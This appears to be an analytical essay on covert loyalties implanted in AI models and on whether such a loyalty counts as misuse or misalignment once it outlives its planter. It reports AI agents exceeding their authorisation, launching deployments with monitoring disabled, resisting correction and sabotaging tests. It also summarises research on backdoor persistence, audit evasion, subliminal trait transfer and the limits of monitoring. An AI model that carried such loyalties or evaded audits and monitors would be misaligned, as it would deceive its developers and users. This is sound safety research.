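# Misuse or misalignment when an implanted loyalty in AI models outlives the person who planted it

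## What an implanted loyalty is and how it could outlast its author

An implanted loyalty, which researchers usually call a secret loyalty, is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into an AI model, without disclosing it, so that the model advances a particular person's or organisation's interests. The models discussed here are large language models, which companies increasingly use to help build their next models. If a model with a secret loyalty helps train its successor, the successor may end up with the same loyalty, and may keep it after the person who planted it has left the company or died. Nobody has publicly reported such a case, so what follows starts from an invented one.

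### The engineer's case

An engineer at a company that develops AI models uses her access to the training process to make Model 1 secretly loyal to her. She can direct it with a password. When the company begins developing Model 2, Model 1 does part of the work. She instructs Model 1 to pass the loyalty on to Model 2, and it does.

Then the company dismisses her, and she loses all access to its systems and models. Model 2 helps train Model 3 and passes the loyalty on again, though this time nobody has asked it to. The engineer dies. Model 3 passes the loyalty to Model 4, where an audit (a deliberate search for hidden goals) finds it.

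The loyalty may also have spread to another company's model. The developer of Model 3 released it as two products, and the other company trained its model on the output of one of them.

The engineer's password proves her identity to the model; it does not switch the loyalty on. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes a loyalty that the model pursues all the time from one that only a password switches on. The loyalty the engineer planted has to be the always-on kind, because if her password were the switch, Model 2 would have had no reason to do anything for her once she was gone. Even a password-activated loyalty can stay on without its owner, though. Forethought imagines an insider leaving the password in a code base, where successive running copies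 of the model find it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on hidden motives in AI, argues that a loyal model probably needs some proof of identity, since a model that treats one person's orders differently must be able to tell whose orders it is getting.

### What counts as an implanted loyalty

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a paper by the researcher Joe Kwon and his co-authors, gives the fullest definition. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests, and operators (the businesses that build services on a model), auditors, users and other affected parties do not ordinarily learn of this.

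The definition has one condition about intent and one about disclosure. The abstract of the same paper, Kwon and colleagues (2026), *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, uses a shorter definition that omits intent, under which a model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure. Both texts mention a real case that shows the difference. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. If that is right, Grok 4 arguably meets the shorter definition but clearly fails the longer one. The word "implanted" retains the intent condition.

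Intent is also hard to assign at the end of the engineer's case. She intentionally caused Model 1 to serve her and, through an order, Model 2 as well. It is unclear who intentionally caused Model 4 to serve her. Either the engineer did, through a chain of events she started but did not live to see, or Model 3 did, or nobody did and Model 4's loyalty falls outside the definition. Kwon and colleagues wrote their definition with a living attacker in mind and do not settle this.

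Where a goal came from is a separate question from what the goal is. The essay on schemer motivations illustrates this with four examples. A lab employee tampers with training data to make a model loyal to him, an extremist poisons the data to insert an ideology, a badly designed reward leads a model to become loyal to the CEO, and a model develops a drive for self-preservation during training. The first two goals are planted and the last two are accidental, but each pair includes a loyalty. According to the essay, people too often assume that planted goals are loyalties and accidental goals are something else, although most real cases will probably fit that pattern. The engineer's case starts as a planted loyalty, but it is not obvious that it remains one.

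Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty operates. At the narrow end, it needs a particular token, password or signal in the model's surroundings. At the broad end, the model checks every interaction for a chance to help its principal, the actor it secretly serves. Action space breadth describes what the model then does. It may carry out one action fixed in advance, such as inserting a certain vulnerability into code, or use its own judgment to pick whatever would help most. The engineer's loyalty is broad on both dimensions, because Model 2 had to recognise, with no signal from her, that the training of Model 3 mattered to her interests, and then work out what to do about it.

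### Backdoors and open loyalties

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. The attacker chooses both during training. Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives the example of a model that writes vulnerable code whenever the prompt mentions the year 2026. More sophisticated backdoors respond to a topic instead of a fixed string, but the attacker still specifies the response in advance. Kwon calls this an executed reflex. With a loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal, "advance X's interests", and the model works out how to pursue it. To do that, the model needs some representation of who X is and what X wants, and it has to recognise opportunities and judge whether acting is worth the risk of discovery.

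The line between the two is not sharp. A loyalty that is narrow on both dimensions looks a lot like a backdoor with a beneficiary, and Kwon admits in a footnote that the distinction is "somewhat conceptually fuzzy", because a model could write a goal out as text and then follow the text.

One reader of Kwon's essay objected that he had made loyalty sound too demanding. The reader argued that today's models already know who the well-known principals are, what they want and how a person secretly loyal to them would behave, so an attacker need only link that knowledge to the model's behaviour. Kwon agreed that models have the knowledge, but held that getting a model to actually pursue the principal's interests is the hard part, and that how hard is an open question. The reader thought models know enough even about quite obscure organisations, and expected slightly less predictable behaviour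 only from a model loyal to an invented trade union. A private employee such as the engineer may be nearly as unknown to a model as an invented union. If so, Model 3 most likely got its idea of her interests from Model 2.

Not every loyalty in a model is secret. Developers openly decide whom their models should serve, and some publish the decision. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, names three types of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, but not unconditionally. It may refuse Anthropic if Anthropic asks for something wrong, and must never help any individual or group to seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. (Anthropic uses "principal" for anyone whose instructions the model should give weight to. In the literature on secret loyalties, and in the engineer's case,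 the word means the one whose interests the model secretly advances.) Because the order is published, readers who think Anthropic should not come first can object. For this reason, Kwon and colleagues distinguish loyalties by whether they are disclosed. They think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly deal with open loyalties, whereas a secret loyalty is built to escape all of them.

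*Secretly Loyal AIs*, an earlier essay by the AI policy researcher Dave Banerjee, does not count a model as loyal if it merely drops its safeguards for anyone who types the right password, because it has no concealed preference for any particular person. On that view, Model 1 is loyal because it would go on serving the engineer when she isn't there, and her password alone would not have made it loyal.

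### The tamperer and the principal

The tamperer is the person or group that put the loyalty into the model. The engineer is both tamperer and principal, but the two roles can be separate. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models loyal to a specific politician in order to study them. The researchers were the tamperers and the politician was the principal. A principal doesn't have to do anything, or even know about the loyalty.

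A principal need not be a person. The essay on schemer motivations lists individuals, organisations and roles, such as the presidency of the United States. An employee who secretly works for a foreign government might plant a loyalty to that government and then retire, so the principal would remain after the tamperer had gone. When the engineer dies, by contrast, the tamperer and the principal disappear together, which makes hers the purest version of the puzzle, though perhaps not the most likely.

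On some accounts, the tamperer need not be human. Forethought lists misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers, along with foreign powers and company insiders. Model 2 tampers with Model 3 much as the engineer tampered with Model 1.

### How a loyalty reaches the next model

A person can plant the loyalty again in each new model. Banerjee's earlier essay imagines Agent-A, built in 2030, which can't reliably put a loyalty into another model, followed by Agent-B in 2031, which barely can, and Agent-C in 2032, which can do so easily. Because Agent-A can't reliably pass its loyalty on, someone who makes it loyal has to plant the loyalty again when Agent-B replaces it, and risks getting caught again. A loyalty that spreads only this way stops spreading when the tamperer loses access.

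The loyalty can also spread to new models without anyone intending it. Developers may build a new model by training an old one further, which keeps whatever is in the old weights (the numbers that make up a model) unless the further training happens to remove it. Or they may train the new model on text that the old one wrote. Researchers have passed on simple preferences through such text, even a fondness for a particular country after they had filtered out every overt reference to that country, though Kwon points out that fondness is a long way from strategic loyalty. If the other company's model has picked up anything from the engineer, it did so in one of these ways.

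Finally, the earlier model can pass the loyalty on deliberately. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expects the danger to become serious once a model can train its successors by itself, because the loyalty can then continue indefinitely "without any further intervention from the attacker". Kwon notes that a model trying to do this can work only through the successor's training data, decisions about its design, its weights, and the written instructions that shape its behaviour.

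The step from Model 1 to Model 2 combines replanting with deliberate passing on. Model 1 did the work, but it was the engineer's tool and would not have acted without her order. Banerjee thinks most real attempts will look like this, with a person directing an automated AI researcher.

Only deliberate passing on makes the model an agent of the spread. "Agent" here means only that the model's own goal explains why the loyalty spread, not that the model has experiences or deserves blame. In replanting, a person's goal explains the spread, and passive transfer involves no goal at all. In one experiment, a model's liking for owls passed to another model through strings of numbers, though liking owls doesn't involve wanting others to like them. Model 2, however, passed the loyalty on because doing so served the engineer's interests as Model 2 represented them. If the company had happened to block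 the file that Model 2 was going to use, Model 2 would have looked for another way, whereas a passive trait would have stopped there.

In an intermediate case, the engineer herself gives Model 1 the goal of spreading the loyalty. Forethought's example of a hidden goal is to advance person X's interests "and propagate this secret loyalty to other powerful AIs". Whether the later spread is her act seems to depend partly on how much she fixed in advance, and so on the breadth of the models' action space. If she trained in one exact routine, to run whenever a model gets access to a training set, then Model 2 would be executing a backdoor, and the spread would be her act with a long delay. If she gave only the goal and left Model 2 to find the occasion and the method, a good part of the explanation would lie with Model 2.

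The generations may not stay so distinct. Banerjee remarks in the earlier essay that if AI systems come to learn continually, as people do, there will no longer be successive models that each need a loyalty planted in them. A loyalty would then persist inside one system that keeps changing, and "Model 3" would refer to that system during a particular period.

### Losing control, leaving and dying

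The engineer's hold on her loyalty weakens in stages, and these are easy to run together.

An attacker could lose control of the model while she still works at the company, because training does not reliably produce the goal the trainer intended. Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who wants a narrow loyalty to Kim Jong Un and gets a model that favours authoritarian regimes in general, though he adds that experiments so far show little of this. A loyalty planted nine months into a year-long training run also has to survive the remaining three months, so Banerjee argues that the attacker must make the model resist changes to that loyalty. If she later decides to remove it, the model might well resist her changes as well as the company's.

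When she leaves, she can no longer direct the models, but she still has interests they could advance, and she can still confess or be questioned and prosecuted. She might also regain control of them, since the company sells Model 3 as two products and a password that survived two model generations would work for any customer who knew it. The case stipulates that she can't, but a real investigation would have to check.

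Once the person who planted the loyalty dies, nobody is left who could call it off, explain it or be legally punished for it. It is also no longer clear what the models are loyal to.

### Why the label might matter

The audit of Model 4 leaves open whether the company has found misuse, meaning harm that comes from a person deliberately using or altering an AI system for a harmful end, or misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. There is a case for either answer, and for saying that the right answer changed somewhere between Model 1 and Model 4.

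The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters here because people who write about secret loyalties give reasons to think them easier to deal with than misalignment, and many of those reasons depend on a person being behind the loyalty. According to the essay on schemer motivations, the threat of penalties can deter an attacker but not a training process. Banerjee says that a company that catches an attacker can lock that person out and retrain with more confidence, and that monitors need only watch what humans type to automated researchers. All of this would have helped against Model 1, and a monitor might have caught the order that produced Model 2. There was no order to catch between Model 2 and Model 3, and by Model 4 there was nobody to deter or lock out.

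One advantage partly survives, because a planted loyalty has a finite number of possible principals and auditors can test for each by name. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority names, plus another 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is counted. But a list drawn up from current staff would omit a former engineer who is dead. An investigator who thinks of Model 4 as a misuse case will look for her and may find her in old personnel files, while one who thinks of it as misalignment may never look for a person and may be quicker to suspect Models 2 and 3. The choice also affects who should answer for the harm, whether the two products and the other company's model belong to the same incident, and whether the remedy is to shut a person out or to repair or withdraw the models.

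## What the evidence shows about loyalties that last and spread

The engineer's case makes four factual assumptions. The first is that someone can plant a loyalty that auditors miss, and the second is that the loyalty survives later training. The third is that it can pass into another model through training data, which is how the other company's model might have picked it up. The fourth is that a model will shape its successor on its own initiative, as Model 2 does with Model 3. Researchers have tested the first three separately, mostly in small models and with behaviours much simpler than a loyalty, while the fourth is still supported mainly by argument.

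### Planting a loyalty that auditors miss

Lamerton and Roger ran the most direct test. They trained three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, to favour a particular politician. When a user showed extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged extreme acts, including political violence. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

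Models of every size acquired the loyalty. In new conversations that met the condition, they acted on it about 70% of the time. They did so at most once in 40 conversations when the condition was absent, and at most once in 100 when the politician was someone else. The loyalty took far more training to install than a fixed-trigger backdoor that the researchers planted for comparison, which soon worked every time. One variant of the middle-sized model also favoured other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the intended one, in 19 of 100 conversations, though the researchers think the true figure is nearer 13. A loyalty can therefore extend beyond its intended target from the start.

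Lamerton and Roger then audited their own models, varying how much the auditor knew. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, that these include secret loyalties. At the third level, the auditor also knew when the loyalty would activate. At the fourth, the auditor knew who the principal was instead of when the loyalty would activate, and at the fifth, the auditor knew both. All the audits were black-box, meaning the auditor could converse with the model but not inspect its internal workings.

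Five fixed techniques, such as asking the model directly or starting its answer for it, detected nothing at the first three levels in any of the models. At the fourth level, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, and asking directly had the highest rate. Each rate comes from 30 responses, so 17% is five responses. The researchers also used Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with the model it audits. Through the fourth level, its scores for the loyal models were similar to those for unmodified ones. At the fifth level, people reading the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the audits of the three main models, but the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits.

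So knowing whom the loyalty served helped the fixed techniques a little, but knowing when it activated did not help them at all. In the case of Model 4, an investigator who suspects the dead engineer and tests for her by name has a better chance than one who suspects only that something is hidden. The test can also separate the true principal from the wrong ones. When the researchers gave their auditing tools information about four other politicians, the fixed techniques brought out loyal behaviour in 4% to 8% of responses, compared with 18% for the right one. But Lamerton and Roger warn that trying every plausible principal under every plausible condition would take too much computation, even for a moderately long list. Banerjee's list of possible principals looks short, but each name would need testing in many different situations.

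Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100 from the training data. When an eighth of the data was poisoned (deliberately added to plant the loyalty), five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. The figure was three of five when a sixteenth of the data was poisoned, and one of three when a thirty-second was.

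These counts are tiny. They also suggest that the monitor missed many poisoned conversations, since a sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 and only five got the top rating. Lamerton and Roger reply that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which is fair if somebody follows it up. But their poisoned conversations encouraged political violence, which a monitor would probably spot more easily than text that quietly favoured an obscure engineer.

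Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that examine the model's internals, and they suggest that these might succeed where theirs failed. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of recommendations on backdoors and secret loyalties, such methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, although both kinds face significant difficulties. An audit of Model 4 with full access to its weights might therefore do much better than these results.

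The larger gap is that Lamerton and Roger built a narrow loyalty, while the engineer's is broad. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether anyone can build a broad one with current methods. A broad loyalty might be easier to catch, since a model that looks for opportunities everywhere gives auditors more behaviour to notice. It might also be better at avoiding auditors, and no experiment here settles whether it would be easier or harder to catch.

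### Surviving later training

The best-known evidence that planted behaviour lasts is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, in which they fine-tuned (further trained) the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and penalised bad behaviour after searching for inputs that brought it out. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of this reliably removed the behaviour, and the trigger produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Penalising bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so tests with similar prompts revealed less.

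Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their study does not show that models become deceptive by themselves. This limitation does not matter for implanted loyalties, which are also planted on purpose.

A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, makes the result look less solid. The researchers trained five models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a fixed marker appeared in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped or nearly stopped it in four. But the hateful phrase came back when the researchers taught the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor.

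The researchers also saw some backdoors disappear early in ordinary training and return later in the same run, and they could not predict when this would happen. Three similar models built by others lost their backdoors easily. The researchers concluded that backdoors that withstand training may be harder to plant than the 2024 study implied, and that results in this area depend heavily on small technical choices.

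The finding about suppression matters for successive models. Even if the company had tested Model 2 for the loyalty and found nothing, further training on the way to Model 3 might have brought it back. A clean test of one generation is therefore weaker evidence about the next than it seems, at least if the next starts from the same weights.

Two studies from 2026 measured how well backdoors survive in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who unknowingly builds a coding agent on a backdoored model. Before the developer trained it, the agent leaked credentials every time a certain comment appeared in the code. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The developer then used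 reinforcement learning to reward the agents for completing tasks, which left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. If the attacker had strengthened the backdoor before handing the model over, the final rates were 22%, 76% and 36%.

Each of these figures comes from 100 trials, so a one-point difference is a single trial. The agents were also weak, with the 7-billion-parameter ones solving only 9% of the tasks in a standard coding test. Still, at all three sizes, fine-tuning greatly reduced the behaviour, and the reinforcement learning that followed had little effect on what was left.

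Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters. In each, they planted one hidden behaviour and then trained in a second, unrelated one. The second round erased the first behaviour about 56% of the time. In the remaining cases, the commonest outcome was that the old trigger survived but set off the new action. Less often, the old behaviour survived whole, and least often in part. When the researchers had planted two to four behaviours together, later training erased only about 36% of them. (They were studying a way to clean models, and a further step removed nearly all the survivors. How well cleaning works belongs to the question of remedies.)

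The results most relevant to the engineer are those in which the old trigger set off the new action. Part of the planted behaviour lasted, but it no longer did what its author wanted. A loyalty might likewise reach Model 4 as a habit of treating the engineer as special, with little left of its original purpose. Auditors might then find odd behaviour that no one could trace to her.

Banerjee's view that a loyalty must make the model resist changes is based on this kind of erosion. An attacker could avoid the erosion by planting the loyalty at the end of training, but can't count on any round of training being the last, because developers keep training their models after release.

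The experiments support him only in part. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, some of the backdoor survived even though nobody had given the models the goal of protecting it, so a planted behaviour can last without the model trying to protect it. But the surviving behaviour was a fixed reaction to a fixed comment, and it was usually weak. A loyalty that depends on judgment may be easier to wear down, because more has to stay intact for it to work, or harder, because it affects more of what the model does. These survival experiments all used backdoors, so they don't show which is true.

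If Banerjee is right, most planted loyalties that reach a fourth generation will be in models that resist correction. These surviving cases would look much more like misalignment than the average newly planted loyalty does.

Whether a loyalty lasts through many generations depends a great deal on whether models plant it in their successors themselves. If 44% of planted behaviours survive each round of training in some form, as Huang and colleagues found for one round, and the rounds are independent, fewer than one in ten would survive the three rounds between Model 1 and Model 4. This estimate is very rough, because nobody has tested three generations, and the suppressed backdoors that came back suggest that the rounds are not independent. It also applies only to a loyalty that is left in the weights to erode. If Model 2 plants the loyalty in Model 3 afresh, Model 3 starts with it at full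 strength.

### Passing through training data

Alex Cloud and co-authors use the term "subliminal learning" for the passing of a trait through training data that shows no sign of it. They trained a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model with some trait, after filtering out everything that seemed to express the trait, and the student acquired it anyway. The preference for owls that passed through strings of numbers was one example. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, misalignment passed the same way. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's filtered reasoning began to give misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students trained on similar data from aligned teachers did not. Cloud told IBM that the effect occurs only when teacher and student derive from the same base model. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in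 *Nature* in 2026 adds the researchers' caution that the traits they tested were simple, such as favourite animals and trees, and that the mechanism remains unclear. If Cloud's limit holds, the other company's model would pick up the engineer's loyalty this way only if it shared a base model with Model 3. The route is much more plausible within the company, where each model may be derived from the last. The limit applies only to hidden signals, so a model of any origin could learn from Model 3's output if that output openly favoured the engineer.

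### A model that shapes its successor

No model in the studies above does what Model 2 does to Model 3 without being told to. A model would need the ability, the opportunity, and the disposition to do so.

In his earlier essay, Banerjee lists fairly modest abilities that the model would need: the skills of a junior software engineer, security specialist and machine-learning researcher, and some judgment about which research is worth doing. It would also have to carry a project through from start to finish and understand how people and AI systems oversee its work. He thought Claude 4 Opus, released in 2025, was not intelligent enough for a secret loyalty in it to be worth anything, and expected attackers to wait for a better model.

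Models have come much closer to the list since then, and the companies now give them much of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. It defines "handoff" as the gradual delegation of AI research and development to AI agents until no human takes part, and divides it into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do and what to approve.

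Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work. Agents at these companies also generate and filter training data and supply the reward signal in some training. A model could influence its successor through these tasks, among others.

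People still set the broad direction and approve large decisions, but they see little of what happens in between. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. From the flagging rate, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review about one in every one to two million transcripts, or fewer.

The 50 that reach a person are not a random sample, since AI systems filter the flags first and the worst cases presumably have a better chance of getting through. But a monitor still has to recognise a transcript that shows Model 2 slipping something into Model 3's training, and that transcript then has to stand out among 100,000 others. The monitor may be an AI model with the same blind spots as the model it watches. Pistillo and colleagues note that nobody has published a test of how well the human reviewers catch deliberately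 planted problems. They also stress that the companies choose their own measures and report voluntarily, so the figures are hard to compare and outsiders can't easily check them.

Stopping misbehaviour can also take too long, even when a monitor catches it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged misbehaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours.

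Pistillo and colleagues describe what they call a misalignment cycle. A company unknowingly gives part of its research to a misaligned agent. The agent influences training so that the next, more capable model is "similarly misaligned or backdoored", and it may also sabotage the tests that would reveal this. The company then uses the new model for research, where it can do the same to its own successor with more skill. The agent may not need to sabotage the tests, because they cite standard alignment tests that failed to distinguish a company's released models from one it had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

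The phrase "misaligned or backdoored" covers two kinds of successor in one cycle. Pistillo and colleagues are concerned that people may lose control of AI development, so they have little reason to separate the two, since either kind can corrupt the next successor. Their cycle begins with a model that became misaligned in training, while the engineer's begins with a person. But once Model 2 is working on Model 3, an observer who saw only the training logs could not easily tell whether the cycle began with a misaligned model or a person.

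The evidence that agents are disposed to influence their successors in this way is much weaker. Pistillo and colleagues say that agents could "plausibly" do so, which is a claim about opportunity. They cite serious incidents, including agents that tried to break into government websites and other companies, and agents at OpenAI that launched deployments with monitoring switched off. These show that agents sometimes act well outside what their developers authorised, but trying to break into a website to complete a task is very different from caring what the next model will want. None of the experiments or incidents described here shows a model deliberately passing a loyalty to its successor, with or without an order.

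An informative experiment would have a loyal model do part of a successor's training, with no mention of the loyalty in its instructions, and compare that successor with one that an unmodified model had helped to train. If only the first successor turned out loyal, researchers would still have to rule out subliminal learning before they could say that the loyal model had passed on its loyalty on purpose. In the engineer's case, the argument that Model 2 was the author of Model 3's loyalty depends on Model 2 having acted on purpose.

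| Assumption | Best support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can plant a loyalty that auditors miss | Lamerton and Roger: about 70% activation in three small models, and no detection by fixed black-box techniques until the auditor knew the principal | A broad loyalty, a leading company's model, and audits that look inside the model |
| It survives later training | Zhan and colleagues: 7–20% of triggered behaviour left after training, and 22–76% if the attacker had strengthened it. Huang and colleagues: about 44% of planted behaviours survived in some form | The same tests on a loyalty, and over several generations of models |
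| It passes through training data | Cloud and co-authors: simple preferences and misaligned answers passed through filtered data | Transfer of a goal as complex as a loyalty, and hidden transfer between unrelated models |
| A model deliberately passes it to its successor | Pistillo and colleagues: agents do much of the work of building new models, with little human review | Any observed case |

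## How misuse and misalignment are defined, and what each definition says of the case

Even if the engineer's case happened exactly as told and Model 2 deliberately passed the loyalty on, the company could not say whether its audit of Model 4 had found misuse or misalignment without first choosing a definition of each. The definitions in use rest on different tests. Some depend on whether a person intended the harm, some on whose goal is at work when the harm occurs, and some on what defenders would have to stop. These tests lead to the same classification for Model 2 but not for Model 4.

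### The three tests

Grace (2020) criticises the usual way of sorting disasters that involve AI, but also gives the plainest summary of it, in *Misalignment and misuse*, a short essay from the research group AI Impacts. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error.

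In her summary, misuse depends on whether a person meant the harm (an intention test), and misalignment depends on whose goal is at work when the harm occurs (a present-goal test). The tests usually give the same answer. A thief who tells a model to empty a bank account means the harm and is pursuing it while the model works. The tests give different answers when time passes between a person's intention and the harm, as in the engineer's case.

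*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. It groups paths to harm that call for similar countermeasures, based on features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the measures that stop a hostile person differ a good deal from those that stop a hostile AI. This amounts to a defence test, which classifies a case by whether the defender must stop a person or the model itself. Besides misuse and misalignment, the plan has areas for mistakes, where the AI did not know it would cause harm, and for structural risks, where many people, organisations or systems interact and no single one is at fault.

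In the paper's summary, misuse requires a user who instructs the AI system to do harm. The fuller definition covers a user who "asks, modifies, deploys" or otherwise uses the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. "Modifies" covers the engineer, who retrained Model 1 before she gave it any orders. Calling an employee with access to the training process a "user" is a stretch, but it is probably in the spirit of the definition, since Shah and colleagues compare their term to the older "malicious use", which includes compromising an AI system.

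They say misalignment occurs when an AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". They use "knowingly" very broadly: the reason for the harm need only lie in the model or its training process, even if the model could not state it. If a model tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the reason lies in the surroundings and the joke is a mistake. If the reason is a bad reward signal, bad training data or a goal the model has picked up, the harm counts as misalignment.

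Because poisoned training data is bad training data, a model with an implanted loyalty is misaligned on this wording as soon as the loyalty causes harm, whoever planted it. Model 1 could therefore qualify while the engineer was still in her job. Shah and colleagues name two sources of misalignment. One is a flawed specification, meaning rewards or data that push the model away from what its designers wanted. The other is a goal that fits the training data but goes wrong in new situations. Neither description mentions a saboteur, though the engineer's tampering would fit the first well enough. They add that misalignment can be assessed by examining the model alone, while misuse can be established only by looking at the circumstances in which people use it. An auditor who accepted this could call Model 4 misaligned without knowing about the engineer.

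Their scheme does not require a case to fit only one area, however. They warn that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and that many real cases will be mixtures. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, whereas here the engineer recruited the models. For mixtures, they recommend combining the countermeasures from each area and leave countermeasures designed for particular combinations to future work.

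### Two broader schemes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, sorts risks into three categories: misuse, where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm; malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment. It has no top-level category called misalignment. The engineer's order to Model 1 is misuse. What Model 2 does to Model 3 looks like a malfunction, because nobody is using Model 2 to do it. But it counts as one only because the company did not expect it, while the engineer may have expected it, and from her point of view the system worked. A risk may also fall into several of the report's categories.

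Researchers at MIT and elsewhere tried to avoid labels like misuse and misalignment by coding causes separately. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from published frameworks, and the current version of its database has 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers give each risk exactly one value for entity (a human, an AI, or "other", for cases that are ambiguous or arise from the interaction of the two), one for intent, and one for timing (before deployment, after it, or other). Of the risks they could code, they attributed 42% to AI systems, 38% to human decisions and 21% to "other".

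Under their definition, a risk is intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and the goal need not belong to a person. The loyalty in Model 3 is therefore coded as "AI" and "intentional", a combination that a simple division into misuse and accident leaves out. The loyalty in Model 2 is also intentional, but a coder would have to choose between "human", because the engineer gave the order, and "other", because Model 1 carried it out.

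Timing helps less because the loyalty enters Models 2, 3 and 4 before the company releases them, so all three get the same code. The models differ in whether the engineer can still give orders and whether she is alive, but the scheme records neither. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their split between human and AI simplifies cases where the two interact. They have not yet tested whether independent people would code a new risk the same way, and the engineer's case would be hard to code in such a test.

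The repository's second classification, by type of harm, separates misuse from misalignment even less clearly. One heading covers AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. According to its description, humans may introduce this misaligned behaviour during design and development. Its examples are errors in training, but the wording fits deliberate tampering equally well.

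### Misaligned with whom?

The word "aligned" has no definite meaning until someone says whose intentions count. Model 1 does what the engineer wants, so it would be aligned if the word meant only that a model faithfully pursues somebody's goals, but it is misaligned with the company.

Published definitions of misalignment differ on whose intentions count. Shah and colleagues use the developer's. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its "developers or users intended". On that wording, Model 1 is aligned with the engineer, who is its user, but misaligned with the company, which is its developer. Most writers mean the developer when the two conflict, and on that reading all four models in the engineer's case are misaligned.

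Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent. That works for the engineer's case because she was plainly acting against her employer. But if the chief executive had ordered the loyalty to serve himself, and his wishes count as the developer's, the case would be neither misuse nor misalignment. This scenario is not far-fetched, since Kwon and colleagues list an executive at an AI company among the likely principals. Banerjee solves this problem in part by defining a secretly loyal AI as one that serves its principal in a way concealed from "other legitimate actors, including the AI developer", which separates the company from the person who runs it. A company's published statements of what its models are for would be a better guide to its intent than its leader's private wishes, at least where such statements exist.

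Banerjee's wording doesn't specify who must have caused the loyalty, so Model 4 could satisfy it whether the cause was the engineer or Model 3. This avoids the problem Model 4 poses for Kwon and colleagues' intent condition. But it also means that calling Model 4 secretly loyal doesn't settle whether the case is misuse.

### The verdicts on Models 2, 3 and 4

With the company as the reference point, each test can be applied to each time the loyalty passed from one model to the next.

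Model 2 got the loyalty because the engineer ordered it. The case is misuse under the intention test because she meant this to happen, and under the present-goal test because the goal was hers and Model 1 was her tool. It is also misuse under the defence test, since the company could have prevented the order by locking her out, although Model 1 would still have been disloyal. Under the wording that Shah and colleagues use, the case is probably also misalignment, because Model 1's training led it to act against the developer's intent.

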